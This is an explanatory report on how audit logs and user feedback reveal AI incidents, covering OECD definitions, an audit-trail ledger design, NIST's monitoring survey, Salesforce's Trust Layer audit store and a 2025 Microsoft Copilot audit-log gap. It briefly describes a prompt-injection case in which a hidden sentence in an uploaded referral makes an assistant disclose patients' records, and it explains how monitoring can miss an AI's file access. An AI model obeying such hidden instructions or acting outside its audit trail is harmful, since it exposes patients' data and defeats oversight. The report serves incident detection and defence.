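# Audit logs and user feedback as ways to detect AI incidents in enterprise systems

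## What enterprise AI systems record, and how a record becomes an incident report

Enterprise AI systems are software products, built on generative AI models, that organisations give to their staff or clients. Common examples are writing assistants inside office software, chatbots on company websites, and tools that draft medical notes or write program code. Like other business software, these systems keep logs, which may record when each request was made, who made it, which files the system opened and, in some products, the full text of the exchange. Users add to the record when they rate an answer or complain about it. Organisations keep this material for billing, security, legal compliance and product improvement, but it can also show that an AI system harmed someone or nearly did.

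Most requests involve four parties. The *customer* is the organisation that deploys the system, and the *users* are the people who type into it. The *vendor* sells the product to the customer. The *model provider* runs the underlying model and is sometimes also the vendor.

### One request, from prompt to answer

A nurse might ask an AI assistant to summarise a patient's record and draft the letter the patient will take home. If she uses the hospital's account, the hospital can see that she opened the tool, and when. If she pastes the record into a chatbot on her personal account, the hospital may have no record of the conversation. The only one would be held by a company that does not know a hospital was involved.

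The nurse's prompt goes to the vendor's application, which checks who she is, fetches the patient's file, adds standing instructions that the vendor or the hospital wrote, perhaps masks names and identity numbers, and sends everything to the model. The model therefore works from a text that the nurse never saw, so a screenshot of her chat may not be enough to explain a bad answer.

The application can produce two kinds of log. An *audit log* is a time-stamped record of who used the system, when, and what data it touched; it may or may not include the text of the conversation. A *session log* is a full record of one session, including prompts, outputs and tool calls (the model's requests for the application to do something, such as search a database). These logs are normally stored on the vendor's servers, or on the hospital's if it built the application itself. The hospital's administrators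 and security staff can read only what the product shows them, which can be much less than the vendor stores. The contract determines whether the vendor's engineers may open a conversation. The nurse can usually see only her own past chats.

Logs of AI systems often leave out the text of prompts and responses. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the data software emits about its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends recording the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) in the prompt and response of each call to a generative model, but makes recording the messages themselves opt-in. An older version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any tool that captured prompts to offer a way to switch the capture off, and gave data privacy as the first reason. A developer who follows the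 defaults will know that a call took place and roughly how long the answer was, but not what it said.

The model provider receives the bundle, runs the model and sends back the answer. It can record the text in both directions, the time, the account behind the call, and the exact versions of the model and the system that served it, which customers can rarely reconstruct for themselves. But it often sees the vendor's account and not the nurse's name, and it cannot see what happened to the patient. Many providers also scan stored conversations for misuse, which is called *abuse monitoring*, and their staff sometimes read them. Under a *zero data retention* agreement, the provider does not store prompts or outputs after answering, subject to stated exceptions, so it may have little to look back at.

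When the model returns an answer, the application may run automatic checks on it and store the results beside it. Each stored result is a *trust signal*, such as a toxicity score or a flag that the application masked personal data. OpenTelemetry has fields for evaluation scores and for labels such as "pass" and "fail". Some products keep these records together. For example, Salesforce, which makes customer-management software, holds prompts, responses, safety scores and user ratings in one store.

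The nurse may then give *explicit feedback*, which is a deliberate rating, comment or bug report, or *implicit feedback*, which is behaviour that suggests a fault, such as interrupting the answer, correcting it, rewriting it or abandoning it. For example, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a user who implies that a plot fell short by asking the assistant to label its y-axis. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead counts corrections as explicit and reserves "implicit" for clicks, skips and time spent on a page. For finding incidents, who receives the feedback matters more than how it is classified. A user types a correction to get a better answer from the model, and it is possible that nobody at the vendor or the hospital will ever read it. If the nurse copies the draft into another program and repairs it there, the AI system's records may show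 nothing wrong.

The patient, who has the most at stake, holds only the letter.

### Incidents, hazards, complaints and vulnerabilities

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a May 2024 paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), proposes definitions that the OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to actual harm, so a bad answer that causes no harm is not an incident. The OECD lists injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could lead to harm but has not.

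If the nurse's AI assistant writes a letter that omits the instruction to stop taking a drug, and the patient keeps taking it and falls ill, the error is an incident. If the nurse notices the omission before printing the letter, the same error is a hazard. An incident doesn't have to injure anyone. It can also be a breach of a legal protection, such as when an assistant shows a user a colleague's medical file that the user has no right to see.

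A quality complaint is about an unsatisfactory answer that endangers no one, such as a letter that is accurate but stiff. A security vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has. For example, a hospital's assistant is vulnerable if a sentence hidden in an uploaded referral could make it disclose other patients' records. That vulnerability exists from the day the hospital installs the product, and it becomes an incident when someone exploits it.

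The records don't fit neatly into these categories. A thumbs-down on the discharge letter looks the same whether the nurse disliked the tone or saw the missing instruction, because the log doesn't show the actual or possible harm.

### Five steps from event to fix

For a record to lead to a repair, five things have to happen:

1. A system records the event.
2. Someone notices it.
3. Someone links it to a cause.
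4. Someone reports it.
5. The report reaches someone able to fix the fault.

In the nurse's case, the product may have kept the text of the draft, or only the fact that she requested one. A pharmacist might notice the missing instruction weeks later without having seen the log. The cause could be an out-of-date drug list in the hospital's files, a change to the vendor's standing instructions, or a new model version, and each has a different owner. If the drug list is the cause, a report to the hospital's IT desk is enough. If the model is the cause, the people who can fix it work for a company with which the hospital may have no contract. Any one step can fail while the others work, and often someone notices a problem before anyone looks for a record of it.

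User feedback ought to help most with noticing problems, but the research on it is only partly encouraging. Few people give any. Sharma and colleagues cite WildFeedback, a dataset of about 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contained feedback, some of it as brief as "wrong". Ratings can also be high when the tool fails users. In *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), 26 college students used ChatGPT as usual for two weeks and submitted conversations they thought worth reflecting on, each with a rating and a note on how it went. The average rating over 194 usable conversations was 4.19 out of 5, yet in 45 of them the student's rating or note indicated that the conversation had not met its goal. One student gave a rating of 4 after 16 follow-up exchanges and mentioned only in the note that the answers were inaccurate about 10% of the time, a problem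 that nothing in the transcript revealed.

The pilot cannot establish a failure rate for workplaces, because its participants were a small group of students who chose their own examples. It does suggest that follow-up prompts can be a warning sign. Conversations that included them failed 30% of the time, against 12% for single exchanges, so a vendor that counted long conversations as a sign of enthusiasm would have mistaken a sign of failure for a sign of success.

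Automatic scoring is not a reliable substitute for user feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model rewrite each faulty answer twice, once with the user's complaint and once without, then asked a stronger model to pick the better rewrite. In some cases, only the rewrite made with the complaint fixed the fault. For planted faults, the stronger model picked the corrected answer in 80.9% of these cases when a small model had done the rewriting and 54.6% when a large one had. For complaints from real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%.

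The figures for real conversations are less reliable than those for planted faults, because the automatic check that decided which rewrites had fixed the fault agreed poorly with human annotators on real conversations (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted faults). The experiment also did not test the safety scores of any live product. Still, when a trust signal comes from this kind of model, a good score is weak grounds for dismissing a user who says the answer was wrong.

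### A design for an audit trail

Ordinary logs help least with linking an event to its cause, because the facts an investigator needs are scattered. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, give the example of an imagined bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later the bank wants to know which model version was running, with which instructions, and who had approved it, but the answers are spread across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The paper proposes recording this information in one chronological ledger, from the choice of model through to its operation.

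After deployment, software around the model would log to the ledger metadata about each request and response, each time a safety filter fired, signs that the system's behaviour was drifting, and the opening and closing of incidents. To protect privacy, these entries could hold redacted summaries and hashes instead of full text, with a pointer to a more detailed log under stricter access. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. It can confirm that a saved copy is genuine, but an investigator cannot recover the text from it. When someone raises a concern, the ledger would also record when it came up, who assessed it, what evidence they consulted and what they decided, such as to patch the system, add a filter, return to the previous version or suspend the system.

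Shared identifiers link an answer to a change in the system. Every entry has a timestamp, an event type, an actor, and codes for the model, the dataset and the deployment. Deployment entries use the same codes to record a new model version, an altered prompt template, or a change in which users have access. The ledger also records human decisions (approvals, waivers of a normal control, and formal statements), each with a named owner and a reason. An investigator at the bank could therefore filter by the chatbot's deployment code, sort by time, and find the configuration in force on the day of the complaint and who authorised it.

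The ledger is also meant to tie outputs to the decisions people based on them, so that a reviewer can judge how far staff relied on the system. This is the least developed part of the proposal. The common format has no dedicated field for a user's decision, so the link would have to go into a free-form "details" entry, and the listed operational events include none for a user accepting, editing or rating an answer.

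Tamper-evidence comes from a hash chain. The software computes each entry's hash from the entry's contents together with the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = SHA-256(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Each entry is stored with its SHA-256 hash, a standard kind of digital fingerprint, and each hash depends on the one before it, starting from a fixed value. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored beside it or the one the next entry depends on, and a checker that recomputes the chain finds the mismatch. However, someone who controls the whole file can edit an entry and recompute every later hash, and removing entries from the end leaves a shorter chain that still passes the check. Neither change can be detected unless someone has stored the latest hash elsewhere. The paper suggests adding signatures and outside timestamping services for stronger deployments.

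One proposal for linking records across companies is to use signed pointers. A vendor could publish a signed reference to an entry in its own ledger, with a few harmless fields such as the model version. A customer, such as a hospital or bank, could then check that its records match without seeing the vendor's private data. This would help an investigator show that the vendor changed something on a given day, but only if the vendor agreed to take part.

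So far, only a small open-source library exists, and it covers a subset of the design. According to the paper, even a complete ledger could establish the order of events but not that one caused another, so the bank in its example would still have to analyse its logs and interview staff. The paper also warns that busy systems would generate millions of entries, and that such logs must not be used to justify monitoring workers. It therefore recommends preferring metadata to raw text, but metadata would again show that the nurse received a draft and not that the draft left out a drug.

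### What practitioners report

The widest survey of how monitoring works in practice comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March as NIST AI 800-4, draws on a review of 87 papers and three online workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 federal staff, another had 26 invited outside experts, and the largest had 157 members of a NIST consortium. About 200 of the participants came from outside government. Two reviewers sorted the comments and excerpts by theme. The quotations are near-verbatim because the team worked from notes, not recordings. The report lists problems that informed people raised but does not measure how common each one is.

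Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its infrastructure provides consistent service. Human factors monitoring covers how people interact with the system, including the quality and transparency of its outputs. Security monitoring covers exposure to attack and misuse, compliance monitoring breaches of laws and rules, and large-scale impacts monitoring wide effects on human wellbeing. The records an incident investigator wants are spread over several of these categories. Logging problems fall under operations and user feedback under human factors, while incident reporting applies to all six.

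Participants complained most about fragmented logs. When an application, a search index and a model run on different machines, each keeps its own record, and it is hard to combine them into one account of a request. Participants could also see little of what outside applications did with their data, and some could not tell which AI tools their own staff were using on personal devices. One participant, asking about harm after the fact, said, "is there some way to backtrack?"

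One participant who had found a problem did not know where to report "model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities", and others said that companies have few incentives to report incidents at all. According to the reviewed literature, a model's developer does not know how people are using it unless the company deploying it, or that company's customers, monitor its use and pass the information on.

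Privacy is an obstacle to that exchange. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and promises of confidentiality to business customers may prevent it from sharing the rest. Removing names only partly solves the problem, because timestamps and details of activity in an incident report could help an outsider identify the user. Workshop participants wanted to review logs for reliability and asked how to do it "in a privacy preserving manner", but none of them seems to have had a settled answer.

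The remaining burden falls on users. Participants expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy, and one of the papers under review notes that people will not report problems if reporting is laborious or if they do not know that they can. Hearing mainly from unhappy users is less of a drawback for finding incidents than for measuring satisfaction, since those users have something to report. The problem is that other users don't respond, and NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of the survey, still lists the burden on users and customers as an open question. Another participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

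## Salesforce: prompts, responses, safety scores and user ratings in one store

Salesforce has built generative AI into much of its customer-management software. Requests from these features pass through the Einstein Trust Layer, a set of controls between the customer's data and the model. Customers can choose to record this traffic in one searchable store, which spares investigators much of the work of piecing together logs from different systems. More than 500 customers use the store, and it handles 20 million model interactions a month, according to *Architecting AI Agent Auditing Systems in Agentforce* by Madhavi Kavathekar, director of the team that built the store.

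### What the Trust Layer does to a request

Suppose a shop selling heaters uses Service Replies, a Salesforce feature that drafts answers for customer-service staff. A buyer writes to ask whether she can return a heater she has opened, and the employee handling her case wants a draft. Salesforce's training unit *Follow the Response Journey* describes what happens next.

The request starts from a prompt template, a set of standing instructions with blanks. The software fills the blanks from the shop's records, such as the buyer's name and order, and adds relevant help articles, such as the returns policy. Salesforce calls this *grounding*.

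The Trust Layer then uses pattern matching and machine learning to find personal data and replace each item with a placeholder. A person's name might become "Person_0", as Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking* explains. The Trust Layer also adds instructions meant to protect the prompt from manipulation. After these steps, the text goes to the model, which an outside company such as OpenAI may run. Salesforce has zero data retention agreements with its outside providers, so it checks the text for misuse itself.

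When the answer comes back, the Trust Layer scores it for toxic language and then puts the real names back in. The employee can then send, edit or ignore the draft. She can also rate it thumbs-up or thumbs-down and, if it was unhelpful, pick a reason. The audit trail keeps the prompt, the original answer, the toxicity scores and her feedback, all with timestamps. Salesforce's *Toxicity Scoring with Models API* leaves it to developers and customers to decide what to do about a high score, since scoring an answer does not by itself block it.

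Masking can cause bad answers. Salesforce gives the example of a ten-digit sales order number that looks like a US phone number. The Trust Layer masks it, and the model then has to summarise an order it cannot identify. The audit store keeps the prompt both before and after masking, and Salesforce's guide for administrators suggests a report that lists the two versions side by side to check that masking works. The same report would show an investigator that the model never received the order number. Keeping both versions also means that the store holds the card numbers and phone numbers that the Trust Layer hid from the model.

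Salesforce turned off masking for Agentforce, its platform for AI agents that look up records and take actions over several steps, because masking slowed the agents and many customers reported less accurate answers. Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* gives the example of an agent that has to find accounts similar to a given one, which it cannot do without seeing that account's details. *Step 3*, a setup guide from Tableau, Salesforce's data-analysis business, confirms that the exemption covers agents. Service Replies, Field Summaries and prompt templates run outside Agentforce still mask data. An unmasked card number in a report would therefore point to a fault if it came from Service Replies, but to normal operation if it came from an agent. For protection, the agents' prompts rely on access controls and on the model providers' promise not to keep them.

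### The tables

The records go into Data 360, the customer's data store, which Salesforce called Data Cloud until October 2025. Bhonsle (2024), who designed the system, describes the tables in *The Einstein Audit and Feedback Data Model in Data Cloud*.

| Group | Table | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Request | GenAIGatewayRequest | The prompt and its settings, such as the chosen model |
| Request | GenAIGatewayRequestTag | Labels, such as the name of the prompt template |
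| Response | GenAIGatewayResponse | The model's response to the request |
| Response | GenAIGeneration | The text of each answer within that response |
| Quality | GenAIContentQuality | A yes/no flag for toxicity |
| Quality | GenAIContentCategory | A score for each safety category |
| Feedback | GenAIFeedback | Ratings, and actions such as accepting or rejecting a draft |
| Feedback | GenAIFeedbackDetail | The specific changes a user made |
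| Feedback | GenAIAppGeneration | The answer as the application altered it before showing it |

Shared identifiers link the tables, so an investigator can start from a complaint and work back to the prompt. The tags then help find the cause. If several bad answers have the same template name, the template is the first thing to check. GenAIAppGeneration also helps, because an application may translate an answer or split it in two before the user sees and rates it. A mistranslation would get the same thumbs-down as a model error, and only comparing the original and altered texts would show which one occurred.

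One request can produce several answers, and each answer can have no feedback or several pieces of it, so counting rows can overstate the number of complaints. Bhonsle's first sample search is meant to return all prompts, their answers and any feedback. But it keeps only rows that match across the tables, so it drops any answer without feedback. Someone who copied it to review a week of drafts would see only the ones users had reacted to, and might not notice that the rest were missing.

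### What the toxicity score measures

Every answer gets a score between 0 and 1 in each of several categories. A higher score means that the text is more likely to be toxic, not that it is more harmful, so a mild swearword that the detector recognises with certainty can score higher than a veiled threat. The yes/no flag turns on when the detector is highly confident. Salesforce warns that a "false" flag means only that the detector found nothing, and that the detector does not always recognise regional language.

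Salesforce's lists of categories differ. The training unit lists violence, sexual content, profanity, hate and physical harm. A company post on Salesforce's detector adds attacks on a person's identity. Bhonsle lists those six plus "toxicity" and "biased", for a total of eight. None of the lists has a category for false statements.

The detector combines a rule-based profanity filter with a small language model that Salesforce trained on more than 2.3 million texts, and it covers English, French, Italian, German, Spanish and Japanese. Salesforce's *SFR-Guard* reports F1 scores for the family of detectors from which the Trust Layer draws. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that are flagged, and a perfect score is 100. The family averaged 83.3 on public tests and 93 on a private set of about 10,000 examples of customer-management work. Salesforce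 ran all of these tests itself, and it made some of the unsafe examples in the private set by altering safe ones. The averages cover models of very different sizes, so they do not show how well the detector behind a given customer's scores performs.

### Setup, delay and retention

Salesforce collects this record only after an administrator turns on Einstein, makes sure Data 360 is running and then switches on audit and feedback collection. Some products also need a particular licence. Tableau, for example, says its audit trail comes only with the Tableau+ edition. Collection can also use up paid credits, although Tableau dropped that charge for its own AI features from October 2026.

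The first data appears within 24 hours after a customer turns on collection. After that, each conversation with an agent takes about an hour to arrive, according to Salesforce's *Exercise 9 (Optional): Analyze Agentforce Audit Logs*. Kavathekar said that the team was exploring real-time delivery for uses such as monitoring agents' health. By the time a bad answer reaches the store, the employee has usually sent the message, so the customer can find the answer there but not stop it.

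An administrator can switch collection off at any time. This pauses the data stream, and reports show a gap until someone switches it on again. According to Salesforce, pausing does not delete earlier records. For the period of the gap, however, the shop may have only the messages it actually sent, because the outside model provider kept no copy either. If a team seldom uses the tool, a gap of a few days could also be mistaken for a period of low use.

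It is less clear how long the records last. Kavathekar said contracts required the team to meet a 30-day retention window for audit data. That could be a minimum or a maximum, and it may not apply to the copy in the customer's own Data 360. A shop that might receive complaints two months after a sale needs to settle this with Salesforce beforehand.

### Five logged answers

The invented records below come from the heater shop's use of Service Replies. The "Correct?" column is for the reader, and the real store has no equivalent.

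| Subject | Draft answer | Correct? | Toxicity score | What the employee did | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | The money will arrive within five working days | Yes | 0.01 | Sent it unchanged | None |
| Returns | The buyer can return an opened heater for 90 days (the limit is 30) | No | 0.01 | Sent it unchanged | None |
| Warranty | The warranty covers water damage (it does not) | No | 0.02 | Corrected it and sent it | Thumbs-down: "wrong warranty terms" |
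| Delivery | The date is right, but the draft repeats the buyer's swearing | Yes | 0.93 | Discarded it | None |
| Opening hours | The hours are right, but the tone is stiff | Yes | 0.01 | Reworded it and sent it | Thumbs-down: "too formal" |

A search for toxic answers finds only the delivery draft, which no buyer saw. A search for thumbs-downs finds the warranty draft, where the employee caught a real error, and the opening-hours draft, where only the tone was wrong. Only the employees' comments distinguish the two, and comments are optional. A search for drafts that staff edited or discarded finds all three drafts.

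None of these searches finds the returns draft, the one most likely to cost a buyer money. Its record has a low toxicity score, no edits and no rating, just like the record of the correct refund draft. The toxicity detector looks only for abusive or dangerous language, and a polite sentence with the wrong number of days contains none. To catch the error, a checker would have to compare the answer with the shop's returns policy.

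Advice that could injure someone is a partial exception, because Salesforce's definition of physical harm includes unsafe advice. If the draft had told the buyer to tape over the heater's safety cut-out, the detector might have flagged it, but for being dangerous rather than false.

Salesforce leaves this check to people. *Trust Layer*, a guide for developers, warns that models can fabricate facts, recommends that a person review most answers before they go out, and says customers are responsible for any generated answer they share. In the shop, the reviewer was the employee who sent the returns draft. If she doesn't know the policy, or trusts the draft because it sounds right, the data store records her mistake as an acceptance.

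The store becomes far more useful once somebody complains, because it can help with every step of repairing an error except noticing it. Suppose the shop refuses to take back the buyer's heater on day 60, and she forwards the message that promised her 90 days. Because the store keeps the full text of answers, the shop can search for "90 days" and find other buyers who received the same promise. The stored prompt would show whether an out-of-date policy article supplied the number, and the tags would show which template was in use.

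### Ratings and quality scores

Explicit feedback could catch problems that the toxicity score misses. Salesforce's developer documentation gives a generated email with misinformation about a product as its example of something to report. The Salesforce interface stores a rating of "GOOD" or "BAD", the answer's identifier and an optional comment. It truncates stored comments to 1,024 characters and does not check what they mean, so a person still has to read them.

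The difficulty is that employees will probably rate few answers. Salesforce does not appear to have published how often its customers' staff do so. Its guide for administrators describes an alert that goes out when more than 10 users have given a thumbs-down. If employees rated 4% of wrong answers, roughly the upper limit for feedback in the WildFeedback conversations, about 275 employees would have to receive a wrong answer before the alert went out (11 ÷ 0.04). The number could be much lower, since people may be readier to rate an answer that annoyed them, and office staff differ from the general public using ChatGPT. It could also be higher, because employees who don't know an answer is wrong have no reason to rate it down. This kind of alert is better at catching widespread irritation than a single serious error, so a customer worried about incidents would do better to have someone read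 every negative comment.

Edits are a more promising signal because employees make them anyway, and a Salesforce application can log drafts that employees edit, reject or regenerate. Most edits may only concern style, so the shop could look for those that changed a number, a date or a price. This would flag a corrected returns period but not a reworded greeting. It would still miss errors that employees failed to spot.

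Salesforce's *Introducing Agentforce Optimization* describes a newer score for agents, which rates from 1 to 5 how helpful an answer was to the user's request. This score is more relevant to the problem than toxicity, but the returns draft might well score highly because it answered the buyer's question directly. Automatic scoring also gave weak results on real conversations, as described earlier, which is another reason for caution.

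Quality scores can lead staff to a fault if they follow them up. In a test, Salesforce's own Help agent scored 59% for answer quality against a baseline of 60%. The shortfall was only one point, but staff read the answers and found that the agent was inventing web addresses, a kind of false answer that a toxicity score misses. They fixed the fault, and the agent scored 67% in the next test. The company found the fault through testing, not through customers' ratings or a search of the audit store.

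Neither Salesforce nor any of its customers appears to have published a case in which the audit and feedback data revealed an AI incident. Customers may have found some and kept them private, so the lack of published cases is weak evidence about how well the system works. But without such cases, the argument that the store can detect incidents rests on its design.

### Who can read the record, and whether anyone tells Salesforce

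The customer owns the record, and in practice administrators and analysts with access to Data 360 read it. Salesforce's dashboards show weekly users, requests and ratings, and someone with search access can read the underlying prompts from every application that feeds the store. In Tableau's setup guide, restricting access to sensitive records is a separate, optional step. A customer that skips it could expose complaints, medical details or card numbers to staff who had no reason to see them in the original files.

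Restricting access also makes mistakes harder to notice. The administrator who can read the returns draft may not know the returns policy, and the service manager who knows the policy well may not have access to the tables. To catch a politely worded mistake, the shop would need to give a few people who know the business a narrow view of the record, perhaps with names masked.

Some of this information reaches Salesforce. Kavathekar said that the system serves Salesforce's internal data scientists as well as its customers, and that it relies on storage Salesforce controls. After Salesforce added an opt-out switch in its Spring 2026 release, Semjonova reported in *Salesforce's New AI Data Setting Sparks Debate Over What Customers Agreed To* that the company's contracts let it use customer data to improve its services and train predictive models unless the customer opts out. The article did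 not deal with audit records specifically, and access for product research does not create a duty to look for harm.

Salesforce describes no step that turns a customer's discovery into an incident report to the vendor. The alerts it suggests send an email or a Slack message, or open a case, so that the customer's own staff can investigate. An internal alert is enough if the cause is the shop's own policy article, but if the cause is the masking software or the model, the shop has to contact Salesforce itself. Salesforce would then have to take a model fault to a provider that kept no copy of the conversation.

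## Microsoft 365 Copilot: missing audit entries and a fault reported by customers

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It answers questions from emails, files and chats that the user already has permission to open. Salesforce can keep prompts, answers and ratings in one store, but Microsoft splits the equivalent record in two. An audit log shows who used Copilot and which files it opened, and a separate store holds the text of prompts and answers. Microsoft runs the storage, and customers search their records through Purview, Microsoft's suite of compliance tools.

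In 2025, two security companies found that Microsoft's audit log was leaving out events it should have recorded. Early in 2026, customers reported that Copilot was summarising emails that their own rules should have kept from it.

### What an audit record contains

When a solicitor at a law firm asks Copilot to summarise a client's contract, the system records the request with no further setup, provided the firm has auditing switched on. According to Microsoft's list of fields, the record gives the solicitor's account, the time and the program she was using. A field called AccessedResources lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot opened to produce the answer. For each item, it can give the name, an identifier, what Copilot did (such as read or modify) and whether that succeeded.

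Three details in that field matter to an investigator. If the contract has a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", the record includes the label's identifier. If one of the firm's policies blocked or restricted Copilot's access to the file, the record can identify the policy. A true/false flag shows whether Microsoft detected instructions hidden in the file to hijack the assistant.

The record also has fields for the model's name, version and publisher, which customers of other products can rarely find out for themselves. When Copilot searches the web, the record includes an entry for Microsoft's Bing search engine.

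Audit coverage used to be narrower. In April 2024, Office 365 for IT Pros (2024), a blog attached to a long-running handbook for administrators, reported that Copilot produced no audit events when people used it in Outlook. A firm that searched its audit log for Copilot use in Outlook during that period would have found nothing, however much its staff had used it.

### Whether the record includes the conversation

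Published descriptions disagree on whether the audit record holds the text of prompts and answers, partly because of Microsoft's own documentation. One Microsoft training page describes a field called Messages that "shows prompts and responses", and Microsoft's overview of Copilot security says that the unified audit log captures prompts and responses. A reader of either page would expect the record to contain the conversation.

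Entries in Messages don't include the text of prompts or responses. Each entry consists of an identifier, a flag that marks it as a prompt or a response, and a flag for attempts to make the assistant ignore its safety rules (a "jailbreak"). Microsoft's example shows only two long numbers, one marked as the prompt and the other as the response. Microsoft's guide to Copilot Studio, its tool for building custom AI agents, says explicitly that audit logs contain only an identifier for the transcript and that Copilot Studio saves the text separately.

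That last statement concerns custom agents, but independent descriptions of the ordinary assistant agree with it. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview*, a consultant's guide, explains that a log entry shows that a conversation happened and which files Copilot accessed, but that the text is stored elsewhere. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* argues that Microsoft left the text out on purpose, because a general log containing it would expose staff prompts to every administrator who could search the log and to any attacker who took over one administrator's account. Splunk sells log-analysis software, and Microsoft's field list gives no reason for the omission.

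The confusion probably comes from how Microsoft Purview displays audit events. Its Data Security Posture Management for AI tool looks up the text that belongs to an event and shows the two together, so a user could easily conclude that the log contains the conversation. At least for custom agents, Microsoft says only that the tool "attempts to retrieve" the chat. If the text has been deleted, the log entry remains without it.

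### Where the text is, and who can search it

Microsoft copies the prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. According to Microsoft's retention page, neither users nor administrators are meant to open this folder directly. Compliance staff search it with eDiscovery, the Purview tool that collects evidence for legal cases.

The two halves of the record therefore have different readers and different lifespans.

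| | Audit record | Conversation text |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | User, time, program, items opened, labels, policy blocks | Prompts and answers |
| Location | Purview's audit log | Hidden folder in the user's mailbox |
| Who can read it | Staff with the Audit Logs or View-Only Audit Logs role | Compliance staff using eDiscovery; members of the Content Explorer Content Viewer group |
| How long it lasts | 180 days by default | As long as the customer's retention policy or a legal hold requires |

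Customers can easily misread the 180-day limit if they pay for Audit (Premium), which comes with Microsoft's costly E5 licence and keeps some records for a year. According to Microsoft's retention page, the automatic year applies only to Exchange email, SharePoint and OneDrive file storage, and the Entra sign-in system. *Control 3.1*, a community guide for regulated firms, notes that Copilot records still expire after 180 days unless the customer writes a policy to keep them longer. Such a policy can keep them for up to ten years. The law firm could thus have a year's record of who opened a contract in SharePoint but only half a year's record of who asked Copilot about it.

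The customer's retention rules determine how long the text is kept. If the firm keeps conversations for 30 days and the solicitor deletes a chat on day ten, the copy moves to a second hidden folder, where compliance staff can still find it. After the 30 days, Microsoft typically deletes it permanently within about eight days. A legal hold on the mailbox suspends deletion. When an employee leaves and the firm deletes the account, Microsoft keeps an inactive mailbox containing whatever the retention policy covers.

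Copilot Studio customers can also choose not to store what users and agents write, and Microsoft suggests a retention period of zero days for those who want this. This protects staff but leaves the firm with only the list of files.

Some administrators used to read the hidden folder with scripts, through the interface that lets programs reach Microsoft 365 data. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders* (June 2026) reported that Microsoft had blocked this access. The change made it harder for administrators to browse colleagues' conversations. It also broke a method independent testers had used to compare the conversations with the audit log, although Microsoft offers a separate interface for Copilot's interaction history.

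### Files missing from the log in 2025

Audit logs need to be complete, because an investigator who finds no entry for a file will normally conclude that nobody opened it. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, who works for the Norwegian security company Pistachio, found that under certain conditions Copilot could read a file and report its contents without the file appearing in the audit log. He discovered this by chance when he needed log entries to test a feature that Pistachio was developing and noticed that they did not always appear.

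The omission mattered because Microsoft logs Copilot's use of a file differently from a person's. As Korman explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, when Copilot reads a document for someone, the log shows a Copilot interaction, not that person opening the document. He thinks this is the right design, but it means that if the Copilot record omits the reference to a file, no ordinary file-access entry shows that the file was read. In July 2025, Microsoft was already telling customers in its documentation that the records included references to the resources Copilot had used.

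Korman reported the problem the same day to the Microsoft Security Response Center, the team that handles reports of vulnerabilities. By his account, the case then went as follows:

- On 7 July Microsoft changed the status of the report to "reproducing", meaning that its staff were trying to repeat the fault.
- On 10 July Korman returned to collect more evidence and found that Copilot's behaviour had already changed. He asked what was going on, and Microsoft moved the report to "develop" without explaining.
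- On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish from the 18th.
- On 14 August, in a call, Microsoft told him that it had no plans to tell customers.

Korman published his account after the fix. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records*, from Office 365 for IT Pros, then repeated the kind of request that had caused the gap and found that the new audit record listed the files Copilot had consulted. This test confirms the repair but does not show how often references had been missing before it.

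Korman later added that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the fault about a year earlier. If so, Microsoft had an earlier chance to fix it, and customers' records may have been incomplete for many months.

### The argument over telling customers

Korman asked for a CVE number, the identifier for a flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft replied that it issues these when customers need to do something to protect themselves, and that here it would update Copilot automatically. Korman read Microsoft's published policy differently and pointed the company to it. Microsoft then added that it had rated the flaw "important", and that a fault of this kind would have received a CVE only if rated "critical". Korman concedes that this second explanation fits the policy, but he disagrees with the policy.

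Microsoft's rule is defensible because cloud companies repair faults constantly, and a public notice for each one would make it harder to spot the few that require customers to act. Customers did not have to install anything to receive this fix.

The fix corrected only later records, which weakens the argument. A hospital might have used the log to show who saw a patient's file, or an employer might have cleared a departing employee because the log showed no unusual access. Either conclusion could have rested on incomplete evidence. Korman notes that some organisations covered by HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records, rely on Microsoft's log to meet the law's technical requirements, and that courts use audit logs as evidence. Organisations that had relied on the log needed to reconsider old findings, but they could do so only if someone told them about the missing entries.

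Notice would also have helped customers investigate. The text of conversations is stored separately from the audit log, so a customer who knew about the fault could have searched mailboxes for answers that summarised sensitive files and compared them with the audit entries. Under the default 180-day retention period, audit records from mid-February 2025 expired at about the time Microsoft allowed Korman to publish, and another week of records would have expired with each further week without notice.

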